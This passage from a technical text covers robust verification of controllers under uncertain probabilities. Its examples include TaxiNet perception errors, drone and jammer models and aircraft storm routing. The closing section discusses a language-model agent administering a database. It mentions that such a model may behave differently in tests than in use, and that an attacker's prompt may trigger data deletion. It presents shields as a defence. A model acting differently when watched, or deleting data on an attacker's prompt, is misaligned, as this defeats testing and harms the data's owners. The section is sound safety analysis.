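So far the controller has always known the true state. A real vehicle has to infer it, often by using a neural network to process camera images. Researchers have studied this problem closely on TaxiNet, a network that helps an aircraft follow the centreline while taxiing. TaxiNet uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's heading angle and how far it is to the left or right of the line. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the line, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020).

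*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) summarises the network's errors in a confusion matrix, which counts how often each estimate occurs for each true position. It divides the sideways position into five bands. On 11,108 images, the network chose the right band 62% of the time:

| True position | Images | Correct band | "Central" band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 4,084 | 84% | 84% |
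| Outermost, one side | 398 | 25% | 38% |
| Outermost, other side | 629 | 36% | 24% |

From one of the outermost bands, the network was more likely to place the aircraft in the centre than where it was.

The study converts these frequencies into transition probabilities. A designer can replace each frequency with an interval. Let $E(s,z)$ be the probability of estimate $z$ in true state $s$, $\pi(z)$ the controller's action for that estimate, and $T$ the aircraft's own transition probabilities. Then

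$$P(s,s') = \sum_{z} E(s,z)\; T(s,\pi(z),s').$$

To keep the intervals on $E$, the model includes an intermediate state for each pair $(s,z)$. Nature first picks the error probabilities within their intervals, and the aircraft then moves according to the action for the estimate it received. Hoeffding's inequality, with 95% confidence for all 25 entries of the position matrix, widens the 38% in the table to [0.29, 0.48]. The resulting model is an interval Markov chain, and its worst case is a guarantee for this controller with this network.

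The model assumes that errors on successive images are independent. Suppose the aircraft leaves the taxiway if, while it is in that outermost band, the network places it in the centre three times in a row. Under the model, the probability of this is $0.38^3$, or about 0.055, and about 0.11 at the upper end of the interval. But successive images look almost the same, so the network may well repeat its mistake. If it always does, the probability is 0.38. The designer can account for this by adding the previous estimate to the state and separately counting errors that follow another error.

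Error rates also change with the light. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives excerpts from TaxiNet's confusion matrices, in which the network assigned images from the centreline to the correct one of four states 91% of the time in bright light and 44% in the dark. A narrow interval measured in bright light is therefore not valid in the dark. An interval that covers both conditions would be valid, but the worst case would then include the light switching between bright and dark from one step to the next. Because an aircraft can measure brightness, using a separate interval for each condition makes the guarantee less conservative.

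The perception component can instead return a set of possible states. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) does this for a simulated taxiing task with 15 states. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that makes the set large enough to contain the true state with a chosen probability. The shield then permits an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set, so it becomes more restrictive when a blurred image enlarges the set.

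Standard conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over all images, which can hide a failure in a rare state. One of the outermost bands contains 3.6% of the 11,108 images above. A method with 95% coverage could miss the true state in all of those images, even though mistakes matter most there. Calibrating each state separately avoids this problem but requires more data from the rare states.

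Engineers can also test the complete loop of camera, network and controller without building a Markov model. *SAVER* (2024), a toolbox for checking neural networks by sampling, did this for an aircraft that starts 5 metres off the centreline and taxis for 100 metres. With noise added to the images, the aircraft's likelihood of getting within 1 metre of the centreline was below 90%. The toolbox's two methods needed only 381 and 126 samples. Such a test catches repeated errors that an interval model may miss, but it covers only one starting position, one kind of noise and one controller.

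### Controllers that do not see the state

The interval Markov chain checks a controller that has already been chosen. Computing a controller is harder because the aircraft does not know its true position. Robust value iteration on the true states would pick an action for each true position, so the guarantee would apply to a controller that the aircraft cannot run, even with wider transition intervals.

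The appropriate model is a robust partially observable MDP, in which the probabilities are uncertain and the controller must act on its history of observations because it cannot see the state. In this model, the choice between static and dynamic uncertainty matters even for some objectives where it makes no difference when the state is observable.

Suppose a drone must land in fog on one of two pads, X and Y. Exactly one is clear, and the drone cannot detect which. On half of all days, the ground crew decides which pad to clear. On the other days, an automatic system clears X for half of the flights and leaves the rest to the crew. The drone's controller receives the kind of day as input. The probability $p$ that the crew clears X when the crew decides is unknown and may be anything from 0 to 1.

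If $p$ is fixed, the drone should always choose X on days with the automatic system, and choose X a quarter of the time on the other days. Its probability of success is then the same for every $p$:

$$\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac{1+p}{2} + \tfrac12 \Big( \tfrac14\, p + \tfrac34 (1-p) \Big) = 0.625.$$

If nature may choose $p$ afresh each time, it can pick 0.5 on crew days and 0 on the others. Both pads are then equally likely to be free on every day, and no strategy succeeds with probability above 0.5. In clear weather, the drone would see which pad is free and always succeed, whether or not nature may choose $p$ afresh.

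Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024) proved in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* that such gaps exist even when the uncertainty is rectangular. In their example, the best guaranteed reward is $66\tfrac23$ under static uncertainty and $65\tfrac12$ under dynamic uncertainty. When the controller sees the state, it needs no memory for such rewards, so nature gains nothing from memory either. But a controller with partial observations generally does need memory, and nature can then exploit the history too.

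Some unknown probabilities become fixed only after a while. In an example from Bovy and colleagues, a town tries out several positions for its drone detectors before installing them permanently, so the probability of detection can vary only during the trial. If the designer isn't sure whether the probabilities are fixed or can vary, the dynamic value is the safer one to quote.

Partial observation makes the computation much harder. Suilen and colleagues note that for tasks without a time limit, no algorithm can find the best controller in every case, even when all the probabilities are known. Programs therefore search for good controllers with limited memory. A certified lower bound for such a controller is still a valid guarantee, but a better controller may exist.

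### Other agents and attackers

An interval can represent another agent if the agent's effect on each transition stays within known limits. Suppose pedestrians step in front of a delivery robot with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3 at each crossing. The guarantee holds even if they react to what the robot did earlier, because a dynamic nature can also choose probabilities based on the robot's earlier actions.

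When an attacker can affect a transition, the bounds on its probability have to come from what the attacker is able to do. Past frequencies don't show this, since someone who jammed 1% of last year's flights can jam all of this year's. A bound based on the jammer's power is safer. If the attacker can decide the outcome completely, the interval is [0, 1] and the model is already a game between two players.

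Separate intervals are too pessimistic when an attacker's resources are limited over the whole run. Suppose a drone's flight has three legs, each of which succeeds with probability 0.9, or 0.5 if someone jams the signal, and the jammer's battery lasts for one leg. The true worst case is $0.9^2 \times 0.5 = 0.405$. With an interval of [0.5, 0.9] for each leg, nature can jam all three, so the guarantee is only $0.5^3 = 0.125$. Adding the battery's charge to the state fixes this. Before each leg, nature chooses whether to jam, but it can jam only if the battery is charged. The larger model is still an interval MDP, and the usual algorithms give 0.405. If the drone must choose between actions and cannot tell whether the battery is empty, the problem becomes partially observable.

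Other situations, such as those where both sides move at the same time or hide their moves, need a proper game model. If one unknown affects several actions, the guarantee also depends on whether nature sees the controller's action before choosing the unknown's value, as in the earlier example with expected rewards of 55 and 75. A designer who models an attacker must therefore decide what the attacker can observe.

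Most other agents are not attackers. A robot car that treats every driver as an enemy may find no acceptable action at a busy junction, even though drivers usually want to avoid a collision too. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2026) lets a group of agents cooperate against the rest while the transition probabilities are uncertain. In one of its examples, two companies share a river, and each either treats its wastewater or discharges it untreated. If both treat it, the water quality improves. If only one does, water of normal quality gets better or worse with probability 0.5 each. If those probabilities can be off by up to 0.1, a company acting alone can guarantee an improvement in the next step with probability at most 0.4.

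Berthon and colleagues study how hard it is to check whether a group has a strategy that works despite such errors. If agents see only part of the state and have unlimited memory, no algorithm can decide this in general, even without chance events. For deterministic group strategies with bounded memory, the problem is in the class $\Sigma_2^P$, which contains NP and is probably larger. This difficulty is a reason to use plain intervals for other agents whenever the resulting guarantee is good enough.

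### Evidence from aircraft routing and simulators

By definition, a robust controller has the best worst-case performance in its own model. This does not establish that it performs better in practice, and the best-known example provides only partial evidence on whether it does.

In *Robust Dynamic Routing of Aircraft under Uncertainty*, Nilim, El Ghaoui and Duong consider an aircraft that must fly 360 nautical miles when a storm may block the direct route. The crew gets a weather update every 15 minutes but can't be certain whether there is a storm until the aircraft is within 15 minutes of the storm zone. In the assumed weather records, an existing storm lasted into the next 15 minutes in 80 of 100 cases, and a new one appeared in 25 of 100. The controller chooses the next waypoint after each update.

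The uncertainty sets contain all transition probabilities that make the records sufficiently likely. Nilim and El Ghaoui preferred such sets because intervals can represent statistical uncertainty poorly and lead to very conservative controllers. With a single storm zone, however, the next update has only two possible outcomes, so each set is a range for one probability and the example is in effect an interval MDP.

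Varaiya (2004), in *Hierarchical Control of Semi-Autonomous Teams Under Uncertainty (HICST)*, reports the fullest results. The delays are worst-case expected values, as a percentage of the direct flight time. The uncertainty level is 0% when the probabilities are exact and rises as the sets grow:

| Strategy | Exact probabilities | Uncertainty level 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoid the storm zone | 51.5% | 51.5% |
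| Ordinary MDP controller | 8% | 25% |
| Robust controller | 8% | about 14% |

When the uncertainty level reached about 70%, the ordinary controller did worse than always flying around the zone. At 85% uncertainty, the robust controller still did 15% better than that detour. Computing the robust controller took about 8 seconds instead of 4.

The designer has to guess the uncertainty level. Varaiya reports a further test in which robust controllers designed for one level were evaluated at others. The ordinary controller was better only when the actual level was below 1%. Above that, the robust controllers had on average 13% less delay, even when the guess was wrong. This is the more informative result because the definition of a robust controller does not guarantee it.

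All these delays were calculated with the same model that produced the controllers, using the worst probabilities the intervals allow. The study did not test the controllers on real or recorded weather, and it covers a single storm in a single position. It shows that a small error in the probabilities can add a lot of delay and that protecting against the error can add little, but not how much delay an airline would save on ordinary days.

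Tests on a simulator separate from the planning model come closer to an answer. In the turbulence benchmark of Badings and colleagues, the drone met its guarantee, while the controller based on point estimates succeeded far less often than predicted. The shield experiments showed a similar difference in safety. In those tests, however, the simulator satisfied most of the assumptions above, including that the noise followed a fixed distribution and that the controller had access to the true state. The tests are therefore good evidence that intervals protect against having too little data, but weak evidence about faulty sensors, hidden states or changes in the environment.

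### Language-model agents and guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes that developers of advanced AI systems should provide quantitative safety guarantees. Its approach has three parts: a world model that describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within the world model. Robust controller synthesis already has this form on a small scale, where the world model is an interval MDP, the specification is a temporal-logic formula, and the verifier is an algorithm with sound bounds.

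Little published work applies interval MDPs to language-model agents or to this proposal, so the case for doing so rests mostly on the analogy with robots.

Suppose a language model administers a database, and the developer wants to limit the risk that it deletes important data. If the model ran about 3,000 independent test commands without causing harm, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence that the probability of harm is at most 0.001 per command. If that bound holds, a session of 50 commands would be free of harm with probability at least $0.999^{50}$, or about 0.95.

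That number holds only if the limit of 0.001 applies after every possible history. But the model's next command depends on the whole conversation, and a long series of failed attempts may make a drastic command much more likely. The model may also behave differently in tests than in use. An attacker who finds a prompt that triggers a deletion can send it every time, which raises the probability from 0.001 to nearly 1.

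With a shield, the developer does not have to predict what the language model will do. The interval MDP describes only the database, the backups and the effects of each command, and the shield blocks commands that are too risky. The guarantee holds whichever permitted command the model picks, even if it is following an attacker's instructions. The developer still has to list the relevant states and justify the intervals. That may be feasible for a database, where commands have documented effects and a program can check whether a backup exists. It is much harder for an agent that negotiates by email, because the consequences depend on how people respond, and nobody has a reliable list of the possible outcomes.
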